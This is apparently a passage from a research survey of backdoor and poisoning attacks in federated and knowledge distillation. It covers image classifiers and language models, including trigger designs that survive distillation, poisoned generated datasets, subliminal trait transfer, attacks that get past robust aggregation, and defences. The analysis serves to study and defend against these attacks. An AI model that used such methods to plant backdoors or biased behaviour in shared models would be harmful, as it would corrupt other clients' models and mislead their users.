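A backdoor makes a model predict the attacker's target class for any input that contains a trigger, such as a small white square in the corner of a photo. Unlike the attacks described so far, it hardly affects accuracy on ordinary test sets, because they don't contain the trigger. To find the backdoor, a client would have to test inputs with the right trigger, which usually only the attacker knows.

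In a weight-based system, an attacker can upload a model that already contains the backdoor, but in federated distillation it can upload only predictions. It is less obvious how other models could learn a rule about white squares from those predictions.

### How predictions can carry a backdoor

A trigger can spread directly from client to client through public inputs that contain it. If the group's combined prediction is "dog" for images of a ship, a truck and a horse that each contain a white square, a student that matches those predictions will learn that a white square means dog.

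Honest clients normally stop a hidden trigger from spreading through distillation. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, Ma, Mitra and Wu (2025) explain why a clean teacher usually protects its student. The teacher has never learned to react to the trigger, so it still predicts the correct class, and the distillation loss pulls the student towards that answer even if the label in the dataset is false. They got around this by adding images that the clean teacher already mistook for the target class. On those images the label and the teacher's prediction agreed on the wrong answer, and the student learned to connect it with the trigger. The attack still worked when they poisoned only 10% of the images in the source class. But they used a single teacher, and in a federation the same images would have to mislead most of the clients.

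The other route needs no trigger in the public inputs. If a backdoor slightly changes the teacher's predictions on ordinary images, a student can learn the backdoor from those predictions, just as Hinton and colleagues' student model learned to recognise 3s from predictions for other digits.

In *BackWeak*, Wang and Zhao (2025) measured how well a backdoor passes from teacher to student in image classifiers. In their scenario, an attacker publishes a teacher model with a backdoor, and a victim downloads it and distils it on clean data. The attacker's and the victim's images came from the same source but didn't overlap. On CIFAR-10, the teacher had an attack success rate of nearly 100%, and students with three other architectures inherited the backdoor with success rates of 93% to 99%. These students' accuracy was less than a point below that of students with a clean teacher. On a harder task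 with 50 classes, the success rates were 70% to 81%.

A student doesn't always inherit its teacher's backdoor, however. When the teacher learned the backdoor at an ordinary learning rate, the trigger worked on the teacher every time but on its student only 3.6% of the time. When the teacher was trained much more gently, the trigger worked on the student 97% of the time. Wang and Zhao suggest that fast training produces a separate rule that hardly affects the teacher's predictions on clean images, so the student can't learn it from them, whereas gentle training mixes the backdoor into everything else the model has learned. Something similar may hold for text, since *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) found that earlier backdoors in language models largely failed to transfer to students, probably because the triggers rarely occur in the distillation data.

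The victim's own settings also made a large difference. The success rate was 18.5% when the teacher's predictions had 10% of the weight and the true labels had the rest. It rose to 86% with a weight of 30% on the teacher's predictions, 97% with 50%, and 99.5% with 90%. Accuracy stayed between 88% and just over 90% throughout, so it did not reveal the difference. Temperature mattered about as much. The success rate was 21% at a temperature of 1 and 96% at 3. High temperatures magnify small differences among the unlikely classes, and those differences carry this kind of backdoor. It probably spreads less in a group that shares ordinary probabilities and trains on them at temperature 1.

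For a federation, these figures are closer to an upper limit than to an expected result, because the student's only teacher was malicious, making α effectively 1. In a group, honest clients' predictions would dilute the small shifts on clean images. However, Wang and Zhao removed the backdoor by repairing the teacher before distillation, which reduced the attack's success rate on the student to 3.3% and lowered the student's accuracy by about four points. This remedy is unavailable in federated distillation because nobody else has the malicious client's model, so a client could only try to repair its own.

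### Planting a backdoor through uploaded logits

*Distributed Backdoor Attack Against Knowledge Distillation-Based Federated Learning* (2026), published in *IEEE Signal Processing Letters*, presents FD-DBA, an attack in which malicious clients in a federation plant a backdoor in the shared model by manipulating the logits they upload.

An attacker can easily put a backdoor into its own model, but the backdoor can reach others only through the model's logits. FD-DBA therefore injects the backdoor through a local distillation step that imitates the later transfer to the shared model. This presumably favours backdoors that survive the transfer, since the results of Wang and Zhao suggest that many backdoors would not. The attacker then uses optimised, distributed triggers. In earlier distributed attacks on weight sharing, each malicious client trained on one piece of a pattern, so no single contribution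 contained the whole trigger.

FD-DBA reportedly achieves high success rates and preserves accuracy on clean inputs, for both i.i.d. and non-i.i.d. data and whether or not clients share an architecture. It also keeps working under robust aggregation, which combines predictions using rules that limit the effect of a minority of clients. This is plausible because such rules mostly screen for outlying predictions, and a backdoor attacker has good reason to predict normally wherever it can.

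Optimised triggers need a control test, though, because an image pattern can fool even models that have no backdoor. When Wang and Zhao rebuilt ADBA, an older attack on distillation, its trigger made clean CIFAR-10 models predict the target class about 95% of the time. Their own trigger did so less than 5% of the time. With a trigger like ADBA's, a high success rate in honest clients' models is not evidence that a backdoor has spread. Researchers can check for spread by comparing that rate with the same trigger's success rate in a federation without attackers.

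The FD-DBA paper calls its attack the first backdoor attack specifically on federated distillation. That can be true only in a narrow sense, because researchers had planted backdoors in FedMD three years earlier using a different method.

### Poisoning the public dataset

In that earlier attack, every client is honest. Li, Wu and Wang (2023), in *Unveiling Backdoor Risks Brought by Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, start from the shortage of good public datasets. A server can ask a foundation model, which is a large general-purpose model such as GPT-4, to generate one. If someone has tampered with the instructions that the foundation model follows, some of the examples will contain a trigger and a false label, and the server will pass them on to everybody. The attacker then has nothing more to do. FedMD spreads and maintains the backdoor by itself:

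1. Each client trains on the labelled public dataset and learns the false rule.
2. It trains on its private data, which contains no triggers. This weakens the backdoor somewhat.
3. The clients upload their predictions for the public inputs. They have all learned the same rule, so the average for inputs with the trigger favours the target class.
4. Each client trains to match that average, which restores what the private data had weakened. Steps 2 to 4 then repeat.

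Li and colleagues generated 10,000 examples for each of three tasks and poisoned 20% of those outside the target class. The tasks were judging whether a sentence is positive or negative (SST-2), sorting news into four topics (AG-News) and classifying photos (CIFAR-10). They ran 50 rounds with either 50 clients, a tenth of which took part in each round, or five clients that took part in every round.

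For comparison, they tested an attack by one malicious client that poisoned 20% of its private data. To help this client, they added correctly labelled examples with the trigger to the public dataset, so that its predictions on them could reach the other clients. The table shows averages over all clients, in percent, for non-i.i.d. private data and different architectures.

| Task and number of clients | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, poisoned public data | Success rate, no attack | Success rate, poisoned public data | Success rate, one malicious client |
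|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, 50 | 65.3 | 65.5 | 4.3 | 86.0 | 0.0 |
| SST-2, 5 | 69.7 | 71.6 | 6.0 | 63.9 | 74.1 |
| AG-News, 50 | 89.7 | 87.0 | 0.1 | 72.2 | 0.3 |
| AG-News, 5 | 90.7 | 91.7 | 2.1 | 19.8 | 41.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 48.2 | 43.0 | 7.5 | 83.8 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 | 44.1 | 39.3 | 7.7 | 87.4 | 8.1 |

The poisoned dataset produced a strong backdoor in five of the six settings. The exception was AG-News with five clients, where the success rate was only 19.8%. It was 75.8% in that setting when all clients had the same architecture, so the results seem to vary a good deal from run to run. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by about five points, but the clients would have had no clean run to compare it with. In a separate CIFAR-10 test with five clients, poisoning only 5% of the examples still gave a success rate of about 75%.

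The last column is more relevant to spread from client to client, because there the backdoor could reach other models only through predictions. It did not spread with 50 clients, where the malicious client was 2% of the group and often wasn't selected. It did spread with five clients and text. On SST-2 the average was 74.1%, so the four honest clients averaged at least 68%, even if the malicious client's own model responded to the trigger every time. The same calculation gives 27% on AG-News. On CIFAR-10 the average hardly rose, so the backdoor can't have been reliable even in the attacker's own model, which also trained to match the honest majority. A malicious client that falsified its uploads directly would avoid that problem.

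Li, Wu and Wang (2024), in *Foundation Models in Federated Learning*, later tested whether repeated distillation preserves the backdoor. They used a related design in which clients upload weights and the server then distils their models together on the generated data. When both the initial training and the distillation used poisoned data, the success rate stayed above 80% throughout. When only the initial training used poisoned data, the rate gradually fell to about 10%, because the clients' private training weakened the backdoor. When only the distillation used poisoned data, the rate took 40 rounds to reach 80%.

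The fading is good evidence for reinforcement. The 40-round climb is harder to interpret because the server also trained on the false labels, with a weight of 0.2. Clients that start out clean predict the right class for an image with a trigger, so their predictions alone could not have started the climb. The labels must have started it, and the predictions could then add to it.

In their follow-up, Li and colleagues also tested seven existing defences against the attack. Most look for unusual client updates, but there were none to find because every client trained on clean private data. On CIFAR-10 with i.i.d. data and a small group of clients, four of the seven left the attack's success rate at about 93%. Pruning, in which clients remove suspicious parts of the finished model, did better than most, but the rate usually stayed above 60%. *Securing Federated Learning against Backdoor Threats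 with Foundation Model Integration* (2024) has since proposed a data-free defence against this kind of attack.

As with any tampering with the public dataset, a log of client contributions would not identify the source. A record of where the dataset came from would help narrow the search, but it might list only a well-known foundation model, and someone would still have to examine the dataset's examples.

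### How a false answer spreads

When the attackers are clients, the false answer starts with a minority and has to spread to the rest. Suppose that 10% of the clients are malicious and always send a probability of 1 for "dog" on photos with the trigger, while the honest clients start at 0. The first average gives "dog" a probability of 10%, and honest clients that match it closely send 10% themselves in the next round. The average then becomes 10% from the attackers plus 90% × 10% from the honest clients, or 19%. The attackers sent the same answers in both rounds, so the increase comes from the honest clients.

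A simple model shows where this leads. It is an illustration, not a result from an experiment. Let $s(t)$ be the probability that an honest client gives the false answer after round $t$, and let $\lambda$, now a number between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives to the shared predictions. The rest of its belief comes from private data that contradicts the false answer. Then

$$s(t+1) = \lambda\,\big[\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,s(t)\big]$$

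The belief stops changing when both sides are equal, which happens at

$$s^* = \frac{\lambda\alpha}{1-\lambda(1-\alpha)}$$

The table shows the belief in the false answer when α is 0.1.

| Weight on shared predictions | After 1 round | After 2 | After 5 | After 10 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.5 | 5% | 7% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| λ = 0.9 | 9% | 16% | 31% | 42% | 47% |
| λ = 1 | 10% | 19% | 41% | 65% | 100% |

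With λ = 0.5, the honest clients give the false answer a probability slightly below the attackers' share of the group. With λ = 0.9, they come close to favouring it, and with λ = 1 they adopt it completely. The false answer becomes the more likely one ($s^* > 1/2$) when $\lambda > 1/(1+\alpha)$, which is about 0.91 if 10% of the clients are attackers.

If λ is exactly 1, the attackers' share affects only the speed. With 1% malicious clients, the honest clients still end up at 100%, but they take 69 rounds to get halfway. The $\sqrt{2}\,\alpha$ limit holds in every round, but it only restricts how far the attackers can pull the average away from the honest clients' mean, and that mean keeps moving towards the attackers.

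For an ordinary false label, λ is usually well below 1. If attackers claim that ships are dogs, any client with labelled ships in its private data trains on evidence against the claim in every round. A trigger is different because honest clients have few or no private examples that contain it. Little or nothing in their data directly contradicts the claim about white squares, so λ may be close to 1 for those inputs.

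λ probably isn't exactly 1. A client that has trained on thousands of ordinary ships will tend to recognise a ship with a small white square on it, so clean data offers some indirect resistance. This may partly explain why the single malicious client achieved nothing on CIFAR-10. The resistance seems to be much weaker once a model has learned the trigger. In the poisoned-dataset attack, the honest clients' models start out giving the false answer a high probability, and there are no malicious clients to renew it. The equation then becomes $s(t) = \lambda^t s(0)$. At λ = 0.9, less than 1% of the original probability would remain after 50 rounds, yet Li and colleagues still measured success rates of 64% to 87% in five of their six settings. A success rate isn't the same as an average probability, but the gap is so wide that λ must have been very close to 1 for inputs with the trigger.

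The outcome could differ in a real system because the model assumes that all honest clients are alike, that students match their targets exactly, and that clients send probabilities instead of unbounded raw logits. It also assumes that the group exchanges predictions on inputs that contain the trigger. If the public dataset has no such inputs, the backdoor can spread only by the weaker route through clean images.

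Tracing is already a problem by the second round, because honest clients are then sending part of the false answer. After ten rounds at λ = 1, each sends it with a probability of 65%. A signed record of that round would correctly list them as senders, although they are victims. To find the source, an investigator would need records from the first rounds, before the honest clients' predictions had shifted.

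### Exchange without a server

In a peer-to-peer system, each client learns only from its neighbours, so the share of attackers among those neighbours matters more than the share in the whole network. If a client has four neighbours and one is an attacker, that attacker supplies a quarter of the client's input, even if it is the only attacker in a network of 100.

The same simple model can illustrate the effect of the attacker's position. In a star-shaped network of 20 clients, one hub is connected to 19 outer clients that have no links among themselves. Each client averages its neighbours' predictions, λ is 0.9, and one client (5%) is an attacker. If the attacker is the hub, the outer clients receive predictions only from it, and the probability they assign to the false answer reaches 90% in the first round. If the attacker is an outer client, that probability settles at about 20% in the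 hub and 18% in the other outer clients.

Belief also falls with distance from the attacker when λ is below 1. If the attacker is at the end of a long chain and λ is 0.9, belief settles at about 63% in its neighbour, 39% in the next client and 25% in the one after that. At λ = 0.5 the figures are 27%, 7% and 2%. If λ is 1, distance only delays the spread, and every honest client with a path to the attacker ends up at 100%.

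In *Convergence Theory of Knowledge Distillation in Asynchronous P2P Gossip Learning Network*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how fast honest peers come to agree through distillation. They trained 20 peers on CIFAR-10 with uneven data. In each step, two randomly chosen neighbours exchanged predictions, and each trained with equal weight on the other's predictions and the true labels. After 70,000 exchanges, the disagreement among the peers' predictions had shrunk by a factor of 40 to 61, even in networks that mixed three families of architecture. Peers that trained alone disagreed 36 to 48 times as much at that point.

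Fang and colleagues also derive how the speed depends on the network, under assumptions about how the models respond to training. The rate at which disagreement shrinks with each exchange is proportional to

$$\frac{\lambda_2}{|E|}$$

where $|E|$ is the number of links, and $\lambda_2$ (unrelated to the weight λ above) is the network's algebraic connectivity. This number is small when only a few links join one part of the network to another, and zero when the parts are separate. A bottleneck therefore slows down agreement, and it should also slow down a false answer that travels by the same exchanges.

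That last step is an inference, since all 20 peers were honest. The results do show that agreement is a poor sign of accuracy. In one of the runs with mixed architectures, the peers agreed about as closely as in the other runs, but their combined predictions were only 33% accurate. A client that judges its neighbours by how closely they agree with one another could therefore trust inaccurate predictions.

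The direct evidence on attacks in peer-to-peer networks comes from systems that share weights or weight updates. In *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning*, Syros, Yar and colleagues (2023) simulated 60 peers that learned to recognise handwritten digits, three of them malicious. The backdoor reached a success rate of about 99% while accuracy on clean images was 97%. While accuracy was still in the low 90s, attackers in central positions were about twice as successful as randomly placed ones, but by the end of training the backdoor worked regardless of their position. An attacker that could see only a fifth of the network did almost as well as one that could see all of it.

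Syros and colleagues found that scale-free networks, which have a few very well-connected hubs, were the most vulnerable, and they attribute this to the hubs. But peers in their scale-free network also had more neighbours, 19 on average, compared with 12 in the small-world network (mostly tight clusters, with a few long-distance links) and between five and six in the random one. The number of links may therefore explain some of the difference. *Data Poisoning Attacks in Gossip Learning* (2024), a simulation study of another weight-sharing method, also found that small-world networks held up comparatively well when malicious nodes sat at random positions. In its simulations, poison spread faster when malicious nodes sent it directly to honest nodes, which were always online to receive it and pass it on.

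Uneven data also helped the attackers. When few honest peers had enough examples of a class, they did less to counteract false information about it. A high λ has a similar effect in the simple model.

These success rates probably don't carry over to distillation unchanged, because the malicious peers multiplied their updates by ten, which is possible with weights but not with probabilities. The findings about position seem more likely to hold, because they depend on which peers learn from which. Testing backdoors in peer-to-peer distillation, with malicious peers in different positions, would show how much of the effect remains.

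In these tests, trimmed mean, a standard robust aggregation rule that discards the most extreme values, left the attack's success rate at 100%. Syros and colleagues then had each peer limit the size of its neighbours' updates to a tenth of what it allowed for its own. With 10% of the peers malicious, the success rate fell to zero, and accuracy still reached 96%. In distillation, a client could similarly reduce λ without needing to know who had sent the poison. It would also learn less from honest neighbours, and the protection might be weaker than that from limiting updates, since Wang and Zhao still found a success rate of 86% when the teacher had only 30% of the weight.

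An attacker may also be able to choose its position in the network. *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning* (2022) shows that the freedom to pick neighbours, which supporters of peer-to-peer systems count as an advantage, can give an attacker as much power as a central server has in federated learning. A fixed set of connections would prevent this, but it is hard to enforce unless one party sees the whole network and decides who connects to whom. Clients would then have to trust that party much as they would a server.

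## Harmful content and bias passed between language models

The faults of a poisoned language model can be harder to recognise than a poisoned image classifier's wrong label, which anyone can see by looking at the photo. The language model might give unsafe medical advice, state a false fact, recommend one company's products or politely refuse to answer questions about one group of people. Clients that train language models together could pass on such behaviour through the token probabilities or text they share.

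Most of the evidence comes from two related settings. In one, a single student model learns from a single teacher. In the other, several clients train a language model together but share weights instead of predictions.

### What changes when the predictions are text

A language model's classes are the tokens in its vocabulary. The smallest Gemma model tested in *Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) has 262,144 of them. Clients can share a probability for each token or only the finished text. The text shows which token the model picked at each step, but not how likely the others were.

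Clients with different models may also divide text into different tokens. For example, one model may treat "utilize" as a single token where another has "util" and "ize". In *FedMKT* (2024), a server's large model and the clients' small ones exchange logits on a public dataset, and the receiver must match the two vocabularies before it can learn from them. The parties also send their loss on each example, and the receiver uses the losses and logits to select what to learn from. A dishonest client could understate its loss to get its logits selected, unless the receiver recalculates the loss.

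Attackers also often need fewer clients to change the average when the models write open-ended text than when they classify clear photos. Suppose the clients' models are asked to name a shop, and the honest clients' average gives 8% to the most likely name and almost nothing to the shop that the attackers want to promote. By the earlier formula, $\alpha > m/(1+m)$, the attackers need only about 7.4% of the clients to make their shop the most likely answer. Leads this small among honest clients are rare for a clear photo but common in open-ended text.

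Attackers may need fewer clients than that. Chatbots usually pick tokens at random, according to their probabilities. If 5% of the clients put all their probability on the shop, a student model that matches the clients' average prediction will name it about 5% of the time. In image classification, the same 5% would change the top label only where it led by about five percentage points or less in the honest clients' average.

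It is also harder to prove that an answer is wrong. Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, give the example of a model that accurately summarises a customer's complaint about thin glass but ends by suggesting that people shop at "Gibble Shopping" instead. They point out that a contractor who writes such training examples can pass them off as creative variation. A log could show who wrote the example, but the group would still have to agree that it was an attack.

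### Bias that grows in the student

Chaudhari and colleagues studied an attacker who can only add a few examples to the teacher's training data and has no control over the distillation. They tested six kinds of harmful content, including advertisements, phishing links and insecure code. With 25 poisoned examples, or 0.25% of the training data, the teacher gave biased answers 69.4% of the time on the task the attacker chose, and the student did so 76.9% of the time.

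They also tested a broader attack meant to affect as many tasks as possible. On tasks the student had not seen during distillation, biased content appeared roughly 6 to 29 times as often in the student's answers as in the teacher's. A low rate of bias in a teacher therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate in its student. The ratios alone don't show how common the bias was, since a rise from 0.1% to 2.9% and one from 1% to 29% are both 29-fold.

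This bias needs no trigger, so it can appear in the text the student learns from, where someone could notice it. However, the attack got past filters for unusual text, bias detectors and language models that rated the answers.

In a federation, the poisoned teacher could belong to an honest client that bought the training data from a careless supplier. A record of contributions would then trace the poisoning to the client, not to whoever wrote the 25 examples.

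### Triggers that survive distillation

A backdoor is harder for a student to pick up, because the teacher behaves normally until the trigger appears. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* covers six published backdoors that make Llama 2 models comply with harmful requests. With the trigger present, the teachers complied with 10% to 93% of 300 such requests. Their students, trained on the teachers' logits for a standard set of instructions, complied with less than 6%. For half of the backdoors, the trigger did not raise the student's compliance rate.

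The words in these triggers occur in only about 1% of the instructions, so the students had little chance to learn the triggers' effect. The same paper introduces triggers that combine several words that are each common but rarely appear together. The common words shift the teacher's probabilities slightly in many ordinary answers, and the student learns from those shifts. In the most successful attack, a Llama 3.2 student with 3 billion parameters complied with about 60% of harmful requests when the trigger was present. The figure was 24% when both the trigger and the distillation were based on the first instruction set alone.

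Success rates like these should be compared with the rates for the same requests without the trigger. A Qwen student complied with 63% of requests that contained the trigger, but also with 45% of those that didn't. A Mistral student with a Llama 2 teacher complied with 21% with or without the trigger, so distillation had made it less safe without passing on a working backdoor. The Llama 3.2 student usually complied with about 10% of harmful requests even when its teacher was clean.

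The results were clearer for a harmless backdoor that made the model answer in French. Students answered in French 50% to 69% of the time with the trigger and less than 4% of the time without it. The Mistral student of a Llama 2 teacher had the highest rate, so a backdoor can pass between models from different developers.

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, directly compared training students on a teacher's logits with training them on its text. With a trigger present, the teachers refused at least 98.5% of ordinary requests. The training material was either sequences of numbers or answers to 3,000 questions from Dolly, a public dataset. The table shows the students' refusal rates (%) with a trigger made of common words.

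| Student | Before distillation | Text, numbers | Text, answers | Logits, numbers | Logits, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 19.0 |
| Gemma-4B | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 85.5 |
| Gemma-2B | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 56.5 |

Students trained on text did not pick up the backdoor. Across the study's four triggers, they refused 1.7% of triggered requests, slightly less than the 2.2% before distillation, while students trained on logits refused 20%. Most of these figures come from a single training run, but the difference is large and appears in both model families.

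The measured refusal rate also depended on how refusals were detected. Mansurov and colleagues first searched for the teacher's exact refusal sentence, and every student scored 0%, including the one with 85.5% in the table, because the students worded their refusals differently. A language model used to judge the answers detected these refusals and agreed with human raters on 98% of 50 examples. A client that searched other clients' text for known bad sentences could miss inherited behaviour in the same way.

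Text can carry a backdoor if some of the prompts contain the trigger, because the teacher's answers then show the backdoor behaviour. Sumit and colleagues tested this in three model families, with a rare two-letter string as the trigger and a fixed refusal as the response. They put the string in 150 of the 3,000 prompts. As a control, they tried six other two-letter strings. The table shows the percentage of answers that were the exact refusal, averaged over three runs.

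| Position of the string | Model family | Teacher, trigger | Teacher, other strings | Student, trigger | Student, other strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Qwen2.5 | 96 | 51 | 16 | 19 |
| Random | Llama 3.2 | 100 | 38 | 47 | 28 |
| Random | Gemma 3 | 100 | 14 | 79 | 26 |
| End of prompt | Qwen2.5 | 100 | 99 | 95 | 44 |
| End of prompt | Llama 3.2 | 100 | 71 | 97 | 6 |
| End of prompt | Gemma 3 | 100 | 13 | 97 | 17 |

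Sumit and colleagues then trained students without any teacher on the same prompts, using the fixed refusal as the answer to the 150 triggered prompts and human-written answers for the rest. With the string at the end of the prompt, the Llama and Gemma students still refused 87% to 93% of the time, so their backdoors hardly depended on a malicious teacher. The teacher mattered more for the small Qwen student, which refused about 10% of the time without a teacher, 62% when it learned from the teacher's text, and 95% when it also had the teacher's logits. When none of the training prompts contained the string, no student learned the backdoor.

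In a federation, the public dataset would supply these prompts. Keeping rare strings out of the dataset should stop this kind of backdoor, whatever the clients send, but would not stop triggers made of common words. Sharing text instead of logits looks like the better protection against those.

These results show that a student's fault can look quite different from its teacher's, so looking for a client whose model has the same fault may not reveal the source of a backdoor. The Qwen teachers refused after almost any two-letter string at the end of a prompt, but their students did so less than half the time. The Gemma teachers that had learned the trigger at the end of a prompt also responded to it in the middle in 44% to 89% of cases, compared with 10% to 14% for their students.

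### Traits passed on through unrelated data

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a preference for owls, had it write sequences of numbers and trained a student model on them. The student came to prefer owls too. According to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*, students mentioned owls more than 60% of the time, compared with a baseline of about 12%. The peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, reports that broadly harmful behaviour can also pass through numbers, and reading the data would not reveal either trait.

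Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student were trained from the same base model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) gives a looser condition, describing the effect as most consistent between models with the same origin.

Mansurov and colleagues' results also suggest some flexibility. They trained a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters on science exam questions, had it write numbers, and trained a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters on those numbers. The smaller model scored 56.3% on new exam questions, compared with 47.4% when the numbers came from a teacher without the exam training. On a harder test the difference was only 1.5 percentage points, and the Gemma students gained almost nothing on the exam questions.

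The cause is still disputed. Nature Asia reports that Cloud and colleagues consider the mechanism unclear and count the simplicity of the traits they studied, such as favourite animals and trees, as a limitation. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect, as its title indicates, to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and adjusting a small add-on. If that is right, it would be only mildly reassuring for federations, because LoRA is also a common way to train language models across several clients.

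### Malicious clients that share weights

There is direct evidence about malicious clients in federations of language models, but these federations exchange LoRA weights. In *Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026), ten clients trained Llama 3.1 8B on 500 examples each. Honest clients used ordinary conversations, and malicious ones used examples of a model giving harmful answers. After 100 rounds, Tao and colleagues sent harmful requests to the shared model and measured safety with a simple search for rule-breaking answers and with MD-Judge, a language model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe. They also scored the model's helpfulness on ordinary questions. Higher scores are better in every column.

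| Malicious clients | Safety, simple rule | Safety, MD-Judge | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.8 | 75.8 | 2.7 |
| 20% | 60.8 | 20.8 | 3.2 |
| 30% | 51.7 | 14.8 | 3.2 |
| 40% | 43.3 | 7.3 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 45.8 | 7.7 | 3.3 |

Two malicious clients out of ten reduced safety from 75.8 to 20.8 without reducing helpfulness. Monitoring only helpfulness would not have revealed this drop. The two safety measures differ by 40 points at a malicious share of 20%, so safety scores from studies that use different measures aren't comparable.

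The set-up gave the attackers somewhat more influence than one might expect from 20% of the clients. Only three randomly chosen clients took part in each round, so with two malicious clients out of ten, about 53% of rounds would include at least one of them. In those rounds, malicious clients would supply at least a third of the average.

Tao and colleagues also tested seven robust aggregation rules with 30% malicious clients. MD-Judge scores ranged from 11 to 21, compared with 15 for a plain average. Their own defence, a small classifier trained on labelled examples to recognise malicious weight updates, brought the score back up to between 66 and 77. But it needs retraining for each base model, and federated distillation has no weight updates for it to inspect.

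In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) studied the opposite harm, in which a model refuses requests it should answer. Ten clients trained Llama 2 7B for 30 rounds, and one of them trained on examples of a model refusing questions about a chosen topic, such as men or the Democratic Party. The shared model then refused 59% of questions about the chosen topic on average, or 66% when the malicious client also changed its training objective. It refused less than 10% of questions on other topics, and its helpfulness score stayed within 0.1 of the score without an attack.

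The attack also got past several robust aggregation rules and detectors. Al Mamun and colleagues explain that a safety-trained model already knows how to refuse, so an attacker needs to change its weights only slightly to extend refusal to a new topic. Filters for harmful output don't help either, because a refusal contains nothing harmful.

Poisoning even a small share of a model's training data can cause serious bias. In a test that did not involve a federation, researchers poisoned 1% of a model's training data and then turned the model into a medical chatbot. It refused 23% of questions from patients of one ethnicity but very few of the same questions from other patients.

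In the control runs, when all ten clients were honest but had no safety examples in their data, the shared model scored only 38.5 for safety, compared with 95 when such examples made up 3% of each client's data. A federation can therefore produce an unsafe model without any malicious client, and an investigator who assumes that someone must be to blame could accuse an honest client.

### Several clients that exchange predictions

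No published experiment appears to test a malicious client in a group of text-generating language models that learn from each other's predictions. The attack on FedMD through a poisoned public dataset was tested partly on text, but the models only sorted it into two or four classes. Tang and colleagues used images to test their attacks on shared logits.

Research on malicious clients is limited, even for systems where clients share model weights. The survey *Federated Large Language Models* (2025) finds that backdoor studies make strong assumptions and run few kinds of experiment. More than a year later, *FedGraph* (2026) still calls the subject underexplored. Recent work on distillation mostly considers a single teacher. For example, *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) studies a method in which one teacher gives feedback while the student trains.

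The closest match, *Distributed Subliminal Learning* (Fenoglio, Dominici and colleagues, 2026), has no attacker. It uses the effect that Cloud and colleagues discovered as a way to collaborate. The researchers trained three copies of Qwen2.5 7B, one to have cats as its favourite animal, one to have pasta as its favourite food and one to have maples as its favourite tree. Each copy then completed 40,000 sequences of random numbers. A coordinator pooled the completions and trained a fresh copy of the same base model on them.

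The new model acquired all three preferences almost as strongly as the original copies, although each participant had supplied only a third of the sequences. The share of its answers that named the favourite rose by 94 to 95 percentage points in each category, compared with 96 to 98 points in the three original copies.

This result is a problem for the idea that honest clients will dilute a bad one. It probably occurred because the preferences don't conflict. The other two participants' training didn't involve trees, so they did little to counter the new model's preference for maples. A hidden trait planted by an attacker could survive in the same way if no honest client had been trained on the subject. The experiment didn't include clients with the opposite trait, so it is unknown whether the trait would survive against them.

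It also had only one exchange, whereas federated distillation usually has many rounds. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists whether traits persist through repeated distillation as an open question.

In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) defend a student model by training a separate teacher on each supplier's dataset and combining the teachers' predictions to generate text for the student. They show why averaging the predictions isn't enough. Suppose two teachers start from the same base model, which gives "Gibble" a probability of 1%. If one supplier's data raises this to 21% and the other's leaves it at 1%, the average is 11%, so half the increase remains.

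Narang and colleagues therefore keep only what the teachers agree on. One of their rules takes the lowest probability that any teacher gives each token, then rescales the results to sum to one. "Gibble" would stay at 1% before rescaling. Another rule changes a token's probability from its base value only if all the teachers move it in the same direction. The researchers report that this approach suppresses deliberate poisoning, hidden animal preferences and unsafe medical advice, and that the student keeps the skills the teachers share.

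The method assumes a record of which supplier each example came from, but no knowledge of which suppliers are reliable. It uses the record to train separate teachers, then compares them to protect the learner. It also assumes that more suppliers teach the useful skill than teach any one harmful behaviour. That may not hold in a federation, where clients often join to learn something that only one other client can teach.

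Narang and colleagues' learner trains all the teachers itself, but in federated distillation a malicious client can send any probabilities it likes. Under the lowest-probability rule, a client that gave one token a probability of 1 and every other token 0 would make that token certain after rescaling. The rule about moving in the same direction doesn't have this weakness.

### What carries over to federated distillation

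Keeping weights private doesn't seem to stop harmful behaviour from passing between models. Models can pass on a backdoor through logits and bias through text. If they have the same origin, they can pass on a preference even through numbers. Adding more clients doesn't stop these transfers, as Fenoglio and colleagues' experiment shows for numbers.

Success rates such as 85.5% come from a single malicious teacher, as with Wang and Zhao's image backdoors. Nobody has measured how much of the backdoor would remain if most of the teachers were honest.

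The collapse in safety with 20% malicious clients also cannot be used to predict what would happen in distillation. A weight update changes the shared model's behaviour on every kind of request, including ones that nobody tested during training, but shared predictions cover only the prompts in the public dataset. If none of these prompts is a harmful request, a malicious client cannot directly show the others how to comply with one, although it could still indirectly affect models with the same origin.

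The failure of robust aggregation in those tests doesn't carry over to federated distillation either. The aggregation rules compared weight updates, which people can't read, whereas a server in federated distillation can see how each client answers a known prompt. If the public dataset included questions about men, for example, a client that refused them all would be easy to spot among clients that answered.

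Poisoned text is a more immediate concern for groups that pool their models' text, because no averaging step limits any one client's influence. In a group of seven with equal contributions, each client supplies 14% of the text, more than 50 times the share of poisoned examples that was enough to bias Chaudhari and colleagues' teacher model.

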